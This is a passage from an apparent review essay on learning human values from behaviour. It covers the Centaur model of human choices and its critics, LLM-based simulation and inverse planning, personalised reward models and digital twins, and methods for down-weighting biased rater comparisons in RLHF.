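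Binz and colleagues trained the network to predict only the participants' responses. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones to train, 0.15 per cent as many as Llama has. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

They held back a tenth of the participants for testing, along with some experiments unlike any in the training data. The table converts the models' scores into the typical probability (a geometric average) that each model gave to what the person actually did.

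| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options, after training on tasks with two or with more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions from a law school test | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the familiar experiments that had one. Some of this lead may come from adapting to the individual, because Centaur reads everything a participant has done so far, while each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody. The comparison on the three-option task favours Centaur, because the specialised model's parameters came from a task with two options. The extra training clearly helped on the logic questions, but 19 per cent is about chance if the questions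 had five possible answers, as they do in the real test.

Producing a whole session is harder than predicting the next choice from a real person's earlier ones, because errors can build up. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play a game with two slot machines on its own, it scored 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. A model of humans should also do badly where people do badly. In a study where participants had to guess the moves of either a person or an artificial player, Centaur was right about the people 64 per cent of the time and about the artificial players 35 per cent, much like the original participants.

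### What the critics dispute

The critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well and that the collection of experiments is useful. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, call the collection a valuable resource. But they and others dispute that we can learn much from the network about how people think.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of the mind has to rule some behaviour out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a network like Centaur could learn to predict people with such memories if trained on their responses. They conclude that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without any cognition in it. They also point out that it has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data. That figure is a little unfair, because nearly all of those parameters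 were fixed before Centaur was trained on any experiments, and that training adjusted about 10 parameters per choice. A better objection is that many participants saw pictures and worked under time pressure, while Centaur was given a text description, and Binz and colleagues hadn't tested people on the text version to check whether they behaved the same way.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a machine works as humans do because it performs as well as they do. An aeroplane's flight, for example, doesn't explain how a bird flies. They tested other language models on a much-studied game about spaceships and treasure. These models had not been trained on the game and could only look up its structure, yet some predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. This suggests that quite different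 systems can fit human behaviour about equally well, at least on that game.

A learner of values could use a network that predicts people's behaviour without explaining it, provided the network takes account of what they are trying to do. In these experiments, the goal appears mainly in the instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested how much Centaur relies on the instructions by changing the text in three ways on the four tasks where it best predicted people.

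- They removed the instructions. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

- They replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, whatever else the text said. Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four, although a model that obeyed the order would have predicted J throughout.

- They removed everything except the keys that the participant had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks.

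Liu and Ding infer that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat her last response or switch. The second test supports this less strongly than it seems to, because if the instructions say to press J and a participant keeps pressing other keys, a good predictor of people should infer that she isn't following the instructions. Centaur also predicted people best with the original text, so it does use some of what the changes removed. But a network that can predict people this well without information about the goal may not change its predictions enough when the goal changes. A more direct test would give people the same trees but a different goal, such as filling the garden with the leafiest ones, and check whether Centaur's predictions shifted as people's choices did.

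Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn their model, Centaur, into a theory, and they show one way to start. In one experiment, people choose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, who differ in reliability, rated them positively. The researchers gave the choices to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which proposed that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. On a measure of misfit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In all of them, someone had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule, which combines the count with the experts' reliability, scored 71.7.

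A designer could use the same procedure to find biases missing from her list, because it shows which choices are predictable but unexplained. She would still have to decide which of these biases are errors, since some, such as giving more weight to a reliable expert, seem sensible.

### How language models choose, and how they read choices

A learner could also skip the extra training and ask an ordinary language model what a person would do or what their choice reveals. Ryan Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that language models overestimated how rational people are. People make the same mistake about one another, so a model trained on their writing could easily have picked it up.

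A learner can simulate a person by asking a language model what it would choose in her place, but this works only if the model's choices resemble hers. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with 360 people. In one task, players chose repeatedly from four decks of cards, two of which paid more at first but less in the long run. All five models did better than people, and four came close to standard strategies for this kind of problem. In another task, players bet on whether a coin was in a red or a blue box. People staked about a quarter of their points when the boxes were split six to four and much more when the odds were better, while OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90 per cent whatever the odds. Li and colleagues warn against using such models in place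 of people. A learner that did so would probably infer that people who bet cautiously dislike winning.

Newer models may be closer to people in some respects and further away in others. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models from four companies questions that psychologists designed to expose human biases. Some of the questions concern preferences, such as how people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. If people receive 1,000 dollars and must choose between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more or nothing, most take the certain 500. If they receive 2,000 and must choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, most take the gamble. Yet both choices are between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000.

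On questions like this, larger and more advanced models gave more human answers. Claude 2 matched the majority of people on one question out of six, and Claude 3 Opus on four. On questions about beliefs, such as how far a trend will continue, larger and more advanced models gave less human and more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two out of ten rationally, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally. These models are now old, but if the pattern has continued, a large model asked to stand in for a person would have human attitudes to risk and unusually accurate beliefs. Suppose a woman buys a rising share because she overestimates how long the rise will last. A learner that used such a model to simulate her would assume that her forecast was accurate, and could wrongly conclude that she enjoys taking risks.

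A model can also misread a choice as a sign of liking when it has a simpler explanation. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people had chosen 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, which suggests a liking for Tenits. In another, they had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, as anyone who wanted more money would. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of one currency or 10 of the other, and a certain payment in one of them. They favoured the certain payment more when it was in Tenits, and the effect was about as large in the second version as in the first. GPT-4o's written answers always treated the choice of 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas as evidence that people preferred Tenits.

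The inference that people like Tenits is reasonable, though the choices alone wouldn't justify it. The prompt listed four such choices, the closest being 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, and they show that people don't value a Tana at more than about 1.5 per cent above a Tenit. Suppose a learner starts by giving equal odds to three hypotheses, which are that people value Tenits 10 per cent more, that they value the two equally, and that they value Tanas 10 per cent more. The choices rule out the third and leave the others at 50 per cent each. The prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which counts against the second.

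Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence of shallow copying. They told the models that people in a study were either unusually averse to losses or unusually keen on gains, then asked which bets the models would take. The models' choices shifted towards the participants' behaviour by about the same amount whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models the abstracts of real papers on loss aversion. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after an abstract that reported a strong effect, and 1.04 times as heavily after one that reported almost none. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may just have been following that instruction. Even so, the result is a reason for caution if a designer hopes to supply normative assumptions by giving a learner psychology papers. The learner has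 to use a description of a bias to correct for it, but these models reproduced the bias in their own answers.

### Leaving the arithmetic to Bayes' rule

A learner can ask a language model narrow questions and combine the answers itself, rather than ask the model directly what someone wants. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a four-step method for doing this.

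1. The language model reads a description of the situation and proposes hypotheses about what the person wants, with a prior probability for each.

2. For each hypothesis, it considers what the person can see and estimates how likely she would be to take each available action.

3. The person acts.

4. An ordinary program updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and the process returns to step 2.

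In ordinary inverse planning, the designer has to list every goal and action in advance. Here the language model supplies them, and its estimates replace the planner.

The main example is a walk past three restaurants. A woman starts where she can see that the Chinese restaurant is open, walks on until she can see the Japanese one, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, she probably wanted Japanese food and settled for her second choice, but if it was open, her walk is puzzling.

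For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses, that she prefers Japanese food or that she prefers Chinese, and both are equally likely at the start. The language model estimates that she would walk past the Chinese restaurant 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. If she walks past it, the probability that she prefers Japanese food rises to 95 per cent. If she then turns back because the Japanese restaurant is closed, the probability stays at 95 per cent, since she would do so under either hypothesis. If she turns back when it is open, the model might estimate that she would do this 2 per cent of the time if she preferred Japanese food and 95 per cent if she preferred Chinese, and the probability falls to about 27 per cent.

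Gelpí and colleagues used 20 hypotheses written by GPT-4o. With the Japanese restaurant closed, the method gave a probability of 48 per cent to the hypothesis that she liked Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When GPT-4o judged the whole matter directly, it gave that hypothesis 1 per cent, or 12 per cent if the prompt asked it to reason step by step. With the Japanese restaurant open, the method gave the same hypothesis 0.3 per cent.

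They then tested seven language models on ten different walks and compared the results with an ideal calculation. When a program applied Bayes' rule, all seven models' answers correlated with the ideal, with a correlation of 0.94 for GPT-4o. When the models did the final calculation themselves, only three models' answers correlated with the ideal. When the models simply judged the walks, none of their answers did.

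The ideal calculation assumed that people almost always take the most efficient path to their favourite restaurant, so this test could not show whether the language models overestimated how efficiently people act. A harder test used 300 scenes in which someone looks for an object in an apartment. With GPT-4, the method identified the person's goal 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 74 per cent for human judges. It did worst when the person had a false belief, scoring 46.6 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for an earlier hybrid that used a specially trained language model and 76.7 per cent for human judges. This is a serious weakness in a method for learning values, because people's actions are most misleading about what they want when their beliefs are false.

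Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the estimates are wrong. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the chess beginner who loses her queen is losing on purpose, to please a younger brother, and that she would then make the losing move 60 per cent of the time. A language model that overestimates beginners might give her only a 1 per cent chance of making the same move while trying to win, which would raise the probability that she is losing on purpose to 38 per cent. If the true chance for beginners is 40 per cent, that probability should rise only to 1.5 per cent. A network trained on real human errors, as Centaur was, might supply better estimates if it responded properly to the player's goal.

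A motive that the language model never proposes can't receive any probability. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that its list of hypotheses may contain stereotypes about what certain people want. Still, a language model can propose goals that a designer would not have thought of. In their last example, it proposed 20 hypotheses about what food a simulated colleague liked, and four of her meals then served as evidence. Only one meal reflected her real preference, because she chose the others due to illness or a lack of options. The method gave a 37 per cent probability to her true tastes for Thai and Indian food, whereas the language model alone gave them 5 per cent and mostly concluded that she liked plain food.

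### From simulating people to helping them

Kaj Sotala is more hopeful about what a good simulator of people could do. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, he suggests that people simulate each other's preferences all day, which is how two people carrying a table can work out who should take which end without speaking. He suggests that kindness only requires them to also find it rewarding when the simulation predicts that the other person will be pleased. One of Sotala's friends collected dolls, which didn't interest him, but he was happy at the thought of her finding a new one. If she lost interest in dolls, he would want to know so that he could stop looking for them.

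If this is right, a machine that simulates people well enough to follow their instructions already has most of what it needs to satisfy their preferences, and the remaining step may be easy. Sotala mentions several difficulties. Language models are built differently from people, though he thinks they already imitate people decently. People override some preferences, such as a small child's, on ethical grounds that vary between cultures. And a machine could end up satisfying the preferences of only one person or a small group.

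The remaining step looks harder when a person's choices, words and feelings conflict. Suppose a perfect simulator of the woman in the canteen predicts that she will take the cake if it is at eye level, that she would say "salad" if asked at breakfast, that she will enjoy the cake, and that she will wish at three o'clock that she had eaten the salad. A machine that satisfies "what the simulation says she wants" must first choose which of these predictions to act on, and, as Christiano argued, more accurate prediction can't settle that choice. Sotala's example avoids the problem because his friend's purchases, words and feelings all agreed.

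A language model has one advantage over a learner that only watches behaviour, which is that its training text includes what people write about what they meant to do, what they regret and what they think others got wrong. With enough of this text, the model can predict that an onlooker would say a man who put salt in his coffee had meant to use sugar. A designer who decides to trust such judgements makes a normative assumption that covers a very large number of cases. But the learner would then inherit the onlookers' mistakes about how people reason.

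## Fitting one person rather than an average

Most of the models so far describe people in general, but a machine that orders lunch for the woman in the canteen needs a model of her. It may have seen only a few of her choices, so it has to determine how much to rely on data about other people.

### When the average describes nobody

Suppose half the diners in a canteen value cake 2 units above salad, and the other half value salad 2 units above cake. With β = 1, the first half pick cake 88 per cent of the time and the second half 12 per cent, so cake makes up half of all lunches. A learner that pools everyone's choices infers a difference in value of ln(50/50) = 0 and concludes that people don't mind which they eat. If it then orders the same lunch for everyone, half the diners will get the one they like less.

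The totals would look the same if everyone were indifferent, so the learner has to know who made each choice. If each diner chooses twice, those with these tastes will pick the same food both times in 79 per cent of cases (0.88² + 0.12²), compared with 50 per cent for indifferent diners.

Engineers run into this problem when they train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score a language model's answers. Raters usually compare two answers at a time, and the network fits one set of scores to all their comparisons using the noisy-rationality formula. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, and the network scores both answers about equally. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with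 Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated users who wanted a robot to go to different places in a maze. A robot trained on the pooled comparisons went to the wrong place for all of them.

When the groups differ in size, the larger group's preference tends to prevail, even if its members hardly care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants and asks them whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students. Most users are well off and would rather read something else. Suppose reading about the grants is worth −1 unit to 80 per cent of users and 20 units to the rest. The average user gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

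Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. They also prove that, in general, no number of comparisons is enough to identify the option with the highest average value. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's hidden differences are spread in the same way for every option, but this is not true of the grants. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Someone who slightly prefers her first choice to a popular second choice can help the first by claiming that the second is worse than options she hates.

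### Borrowing from other people

The learner could avoid averaging by fitting each person separately, but then a few untypical lunches could badly mislead it. Hierarchical modelling is a compromise, and its simplest form works as follows.

1. The learner assumes that each person's taste comes from a population with mean μ and variance τ².

2. It treats each observation of a person as her taste plus random noise with variance σ².

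3. It estimates the population from everyone's data. If it has n observations of each person, their averages should vary by τ² + σ²/n. The learner can subtract the part due to noise to find how much people really differ.

4. It estimates each person's taste as w × her own average + (1 − w) × μ, where

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Suppose people rate how much more they enjoyed cake than salad, with a population mean of μ = 0, a variance between people of τ² = 1, and a variance within one person's ratings of σ² = 4. One woman's ratings average 2. If she has given four ratings, the weight on her own average, w, is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the learner estimates her taste at 1. If she has given thirty-six, w is 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, and the estimate is 1.8. With fewer ratings, the estimate stays closer to the population mean. There is usually no such simple formula for learning from choices, but the learner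 can get the same effect by using the population distribution as its prior in Bayes' rule. Amortised inference can make this fast.

Pulling estimates towards the mean reduces the average error but increases the error for unusual people. A woman whose true taste is 3 would get an estimate of about 1.5 after four ratings. When the population contains distinct groups, the estimate can also match nobody's taste. In the canteen with tastes of 2 and −2, μ is 0 and τ² is 4, so a single rating of 2 gives w = 0.5 and an estimate of 1. A learner whose model included the two groups would instead give the person who made that rating an 88 per cent chance of being a cake lover.

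### When tastes and biases both vary

People differ in their biases as well as their tastes. If the learner fits one to each person but assumes the other is the same for everyone, its errors about the second distort its estimates of the first.

Carla and Dina pick cake equally often, but for different reasons. Carla prefers salad by 2 units, but putting the cake at eye level adds 4 to its appeal for her. Dina prefers cake by 2 and ignores the shelf. Both therefore behave as if cake were 2 units better. If the learner assumes that eye level adds 2 for everyone, which is the correct average, it will infer that both women are indifferent, which is true only of their average taste. Observing more lunches doesn't help, because it raises w and makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

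The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone has the same taste and differs only in carelessness. If the learner assumes that all diners value cake 2 units above salad, its best fit for a woman who picks salad 88 per cent of the time is a β of 0, which treats her as choosing at random even though she clearly prefers salad.

The learner can separate taste from bias by varying the lunch, but not by repeating it. If the canteen puts the salad at eye level, Carla will behave as if cake were 6 units worse than salad, while Dina will behave as before. The average of Carla's two results, 2 and −6, is −2, which is her taste, and half the difference between them is 4, which is her bias. This assumes that eye level adds the same amount to either food and doesn't change how much she enjoys it. To separate β from the strength of her tastes, the learner also needs a choice with a known stake, such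 as a discount on the salad, and it must know what the money is worth to her.

If lunches vary, a hierarchical learner can fit a mean and a variance for tastes and for biases, pooling information about both across diners. But if the canteen never moves the cake, then even with data from a million other diners, the learner can't tell which of them resemble Carla and which resemble Dina.

### Learning hidden differences from comparisons

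In these examples the designer decides in advance how people may differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to look for signs of any hidden difference. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, and a wide range suggests that the judgements depend on something missing from the model's input. They tested it on comparisons in which some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless, without labelling which was which. In one version, the answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the researchers combined the two. The method can show that raters disagree, but not what a particular rater wants.

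Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced, infers a user's preferences from a few of her comparisons between answers. One network converts those comparisons into a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that describes her. A second network scores answers for a person with that description, and the noisy-rationality formula turns the scores into the probability that she prefers one answer to another. In training, the networks learn to predict the user's other comparisons, with a penalty for moving z far from a prior that all users share. The penalty plays the same role as the pull towards the mean in a hierarchical model.

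They tested this on simulated users who each judged answers by a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two types of user, it predicted 75 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary reward model. With four types, the figures were 61 and 53 per cent. The researchers had removed comparisons on which all the users agreed, so a model fitted to the average user was bound to do badly. In a separate test with robots, choosing the most informative questions halved the number that each user had to answer.

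Poddar and colleagues mainly consider people with different but reasonable preferences, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrationality as another hidden difference. z does not distinguish preferences from irrationality, so a user who picks long answers because she wants the detail can get the same z as one who is merely impressed by length.

Real users are harder to predict than simulated ones. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons by 854 people from two public datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The typical user had made only 7 comparisons in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. Variational preference learning and two other personalised methods correctly predicted between 54 and 61 per cent of choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers deliberately made the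 test hard by keeping only comparisons on which five language models disagreed.

Ryan and colleagues' own method asks a language model to guess why a user made her choices. It keeps the guesses that help predict her other choices and turns them into a short written description of her. With one mid-sized model as the judge, this raised accuracy from 54 to 62 per cent on Chatbot Arena (with a margin of error of about 4 points) and from 53 to 55 per cent on PRISM. The description, unlike z, is in plain words, so a person can read it and see where it is wrong.

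Later work continues both lines. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts variational preference learning to federated training, in which users' data stay on their own devices, and gives each user a separate posterior. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, build a reward model that is close to the hierarchical one above:

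weights for a user = weights for the population + that user's deviation

The weights measure how much each of several learned qualities matters to the user. They can be negative, so one user can like what another dislikes. A penalty on large deviations pulls each user's weights towards the population's.

On simulated users with built-in tastes, a user's own weights predicted her choices 40 percentage points better than another user's weights did. On two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own weights did no better than another user's. Half of the 200 users in Community Alignment had made at least 225 comparisons, yet setting every user's deviation from the average weights to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Using five comparisons to fit a new user's deviation made predictions about 1 point worse than treating her as average.

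One would expect this if τ² were close to zero, but it doesn't show that people want the same things. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so the method can find strong differences of that form. They accept that it may miss weaker ones, or ones that the underlying network represents differently. They also found that LoRe, an earlier method of the same kind, was much less accurate than its published figures, and say its developers told them privately that a bug had affected those figures. Together with Ryan and colleagues' results, this suggests that gains on simulated users poorly predict gains on real ones.

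### Copies of individual people

A few dozen comparisons may contain too little information about a person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected far more in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. A language model read what each person had said and predicted answers it hadn't seen. The table shows survey results from a revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5.

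| Basis of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75 per cent, so the last column is less impressive than it looks. It is fairer to say that the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between predictions from demographic details and the person's own consistency. A learner can also score higher than that consistency. A diner who picks cake 88 per cent of the time will match her own earlier choice in only 79 per cent of cases, but a learner that always predicts cake will be right 88 per cent of the time.

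The games matter more to a learner of values, because participants' choices there cost them money. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographic details were off by 0.27 on average, and predictions from the interview and survey by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Even with the extra information, the simulated players' choices were too close to those that would earn them the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values turn into behaviour when something is at stake.

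In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then put the same people and their twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. They scored accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's, so an answer that is one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

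| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The extra answers improved the model's ranking of people more than its predictions of what each person would say. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographic details might predict 3 for both. Given their full histories, it might predict 3 and 5, which ranks them correctly but is still off by 1 for each.

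The paper compares the base model to a prior and finds that the twins stay too close to it. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. In the formula above, this means w was too small. On questions with right answers, the twins also showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they simulated. Using Centaur as the base model instead of GPT-4.1 gave worse results.

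Park and colleagues found the opposite for their fullest simulations on the General Social Survey, which matched the real person's answers 73 per cent of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64 per cent. The most likely reason is that the model's input already included the person's answers to similar questions. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about new things, and the money games were also new to Park and colleagues' simulations. A simulation of someone seems to work best on topics close to what she has already told it, but a machine acting for her would often have to go beyond those topics.

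Such detailed records are also sensitive. Park and colleagues have not released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and say that nobody will use them commercially. Three of the researchers have founded a company that develops simulations of people, but only after the team had designed the study, collected the data and done the first analyses.

### Inferring one value from another

Nobody's choices or answers could cover everything they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because he assumes that the cousin values being healthy and believes that scorpions are dangerous. This method fills gaps in the data by reasoning from the person's other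 values, whereas hierarchical models use data from other people.

His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, according to her own beliefs, to the expected value of a further outcome x. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her chance of flu from 10 to 4 per cent. The impact of being vaccinated is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she dislikes the injection itself by 1, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, the impact falls to 0 and she no longer wants the vaccine.

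A learner can also reason from actions to goals. If it sees Miriam get vaccinated, it can infer that she wants to avoid flu and predict that she will value other ways of avoiding it. A learner using ordinary IRL might infer only that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and book her another injection after she is already immune.

The method needs Miriam's beliefs as well as her basic values, since someone who thinks the vaccine causes flu will not want it. It also assumes that people value the means to their ends as much as their beliefs imply. De Font-Reaulx supports this with evidence from neuroscience that people calculate expected values, but they could do so and still be inconsistent, like the woman who joins a gym for her health and then would rather go home. The learner would overestimate how much she wants to exercise if it started from her wish to be healthy, and underestimate how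 much she cares about her health if it started from her evenings at home. The paper reports no experiment on how often people's values are consistent enough for such inferences to work.

Even a consistent person can want something because of a false belief. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, a man values smoking only because he thinks it hardly affects his health. A learner with the formula could calculate both what smoking is worth to him given his actual beliefs and what it would be worth if he knew the risks. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of the two values a machine should act on.

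## Correcting biased judgements in the training of language models

Companies that train language models also face the question of whether to act on what a person expresses or on what she would want without her error, because much of the training relies on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers fit a reward model to raters' comparisons of answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters make the same mistakes as other people, and the standard method has no way to represent a mistake that most raters share.

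### From comparisons to rewards

The usual assumption about how a rater chooses between answers A and B is

P(A preferred) = σ(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns any number into a probability, for example 0.5 at zero, 0.88 at 2 and 0.12 at −2. This is noisy rationality with two options. Training adjusts the rewards until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible.

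In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

If three raters in four prefer an answer that makes this mistake, a reward model with β = 1 scores it ln(3) ≈ 1.1 higher than the correct answer, and hiring more raters only makes that figure more precise. The problem is that most raters err in the same direction, whereas the diners simply had opposite tastes. The language model earns the most reward by always giving the higher-scoring answer, so a mistake that three quarters of raters make can end up in nearly all its answers.

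### Trusting some comparisons less

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A second language model, the judge, reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice. It estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the comparison then gets

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the score at which β falls to a half and k sets how sharply it falls. With the values they used for their larger dataset, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, a score of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95 and a score of 0.5 gives 0.05. The curve is so steep that the method comes close to deleting the comparisons that the judge flags.

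To see what a lower β does, take a single comparison. Training widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer with a force of

β × (1 − σ(β × gap))

When the two rewards are equal, the force is β/2. Lowering β from 1 to 0.2 cuts it from 0.5 to 0.1, but it still pushes towards the answer the rater chose. If every rater makes the Linda mistake, the wrong answer still ends up with the higher score, only more slowly. Reversing the effect would require a negative β, which this formula never gives.

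The correction can succeed if some raters avoid the mistake. Suppose three raters choose the wrong answer, each with a β of 0.2, and one chooses the right answer with a β of 1. At equal rewards, the force is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for the wrong answer and 0.5 for the right one, and training settles with the right answer's reward about 0.7 higher. If the judge is less sure and lowers β for the three raters only to 0.5, the wrong answer still ends with the higher reward, by about 0.6 instead of the 1.1 it would have without the correction. Lowering β equally for all four raters would not help because, as with the cake, the data fix only the product of β and the difference in reward. With every β at 0.2, the wrong answer's reward would end 5.5 higher.

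Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. The researchers did not use human raters. They paired a correct answer with a biased one and marked the biased one as preferred in a chosen share of comparisons. The table shows how often Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered new CogBias questions correctly after training. Before training, it was right 42.4 per cent of the time.

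| Biased comparisons for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did as badly as fixing it at 1, as the arithmetic suggests it should. On BRU, the method scored 49 per cent and the fixed values about 10 per cent, though there were only 21 test questions. The method failed on BRU when the judge scored only how tempting the question was, regardless of which answer the rater chose. This also makes sense, because such a score lowers β equally for raters who get the Linda problem wrong and those who get it right.

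The gains depended heavily on how often the judge was right. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85 per cent of the time, but by no more than one point for the four on which it was little better than chance. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores and found that the weights still did more good than harm, but they did not retrain the language model with the noisy scores. Random noise is also a mild test, because a judge that had learned the raters' bias from human text would make errors that were all in the same direction.

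The judge also relies on another normative assumption, about what counts as a bias. In these tests, much of that assumption came from the datasets, which labelled one answer as correct. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias in CogBias to find the biases on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts for those biases. The label for the Linda problem is uncontroversial. But suppose a rater prefers the financial advice that avoids a possible loss. A judge that classes loss aversion as a bias would give her comparison almost no weight, although her choices alone cannot show that loss aversion is a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological research has found people less rational. This reply is more convincing for probability puzzles than for attitudes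 to risk.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

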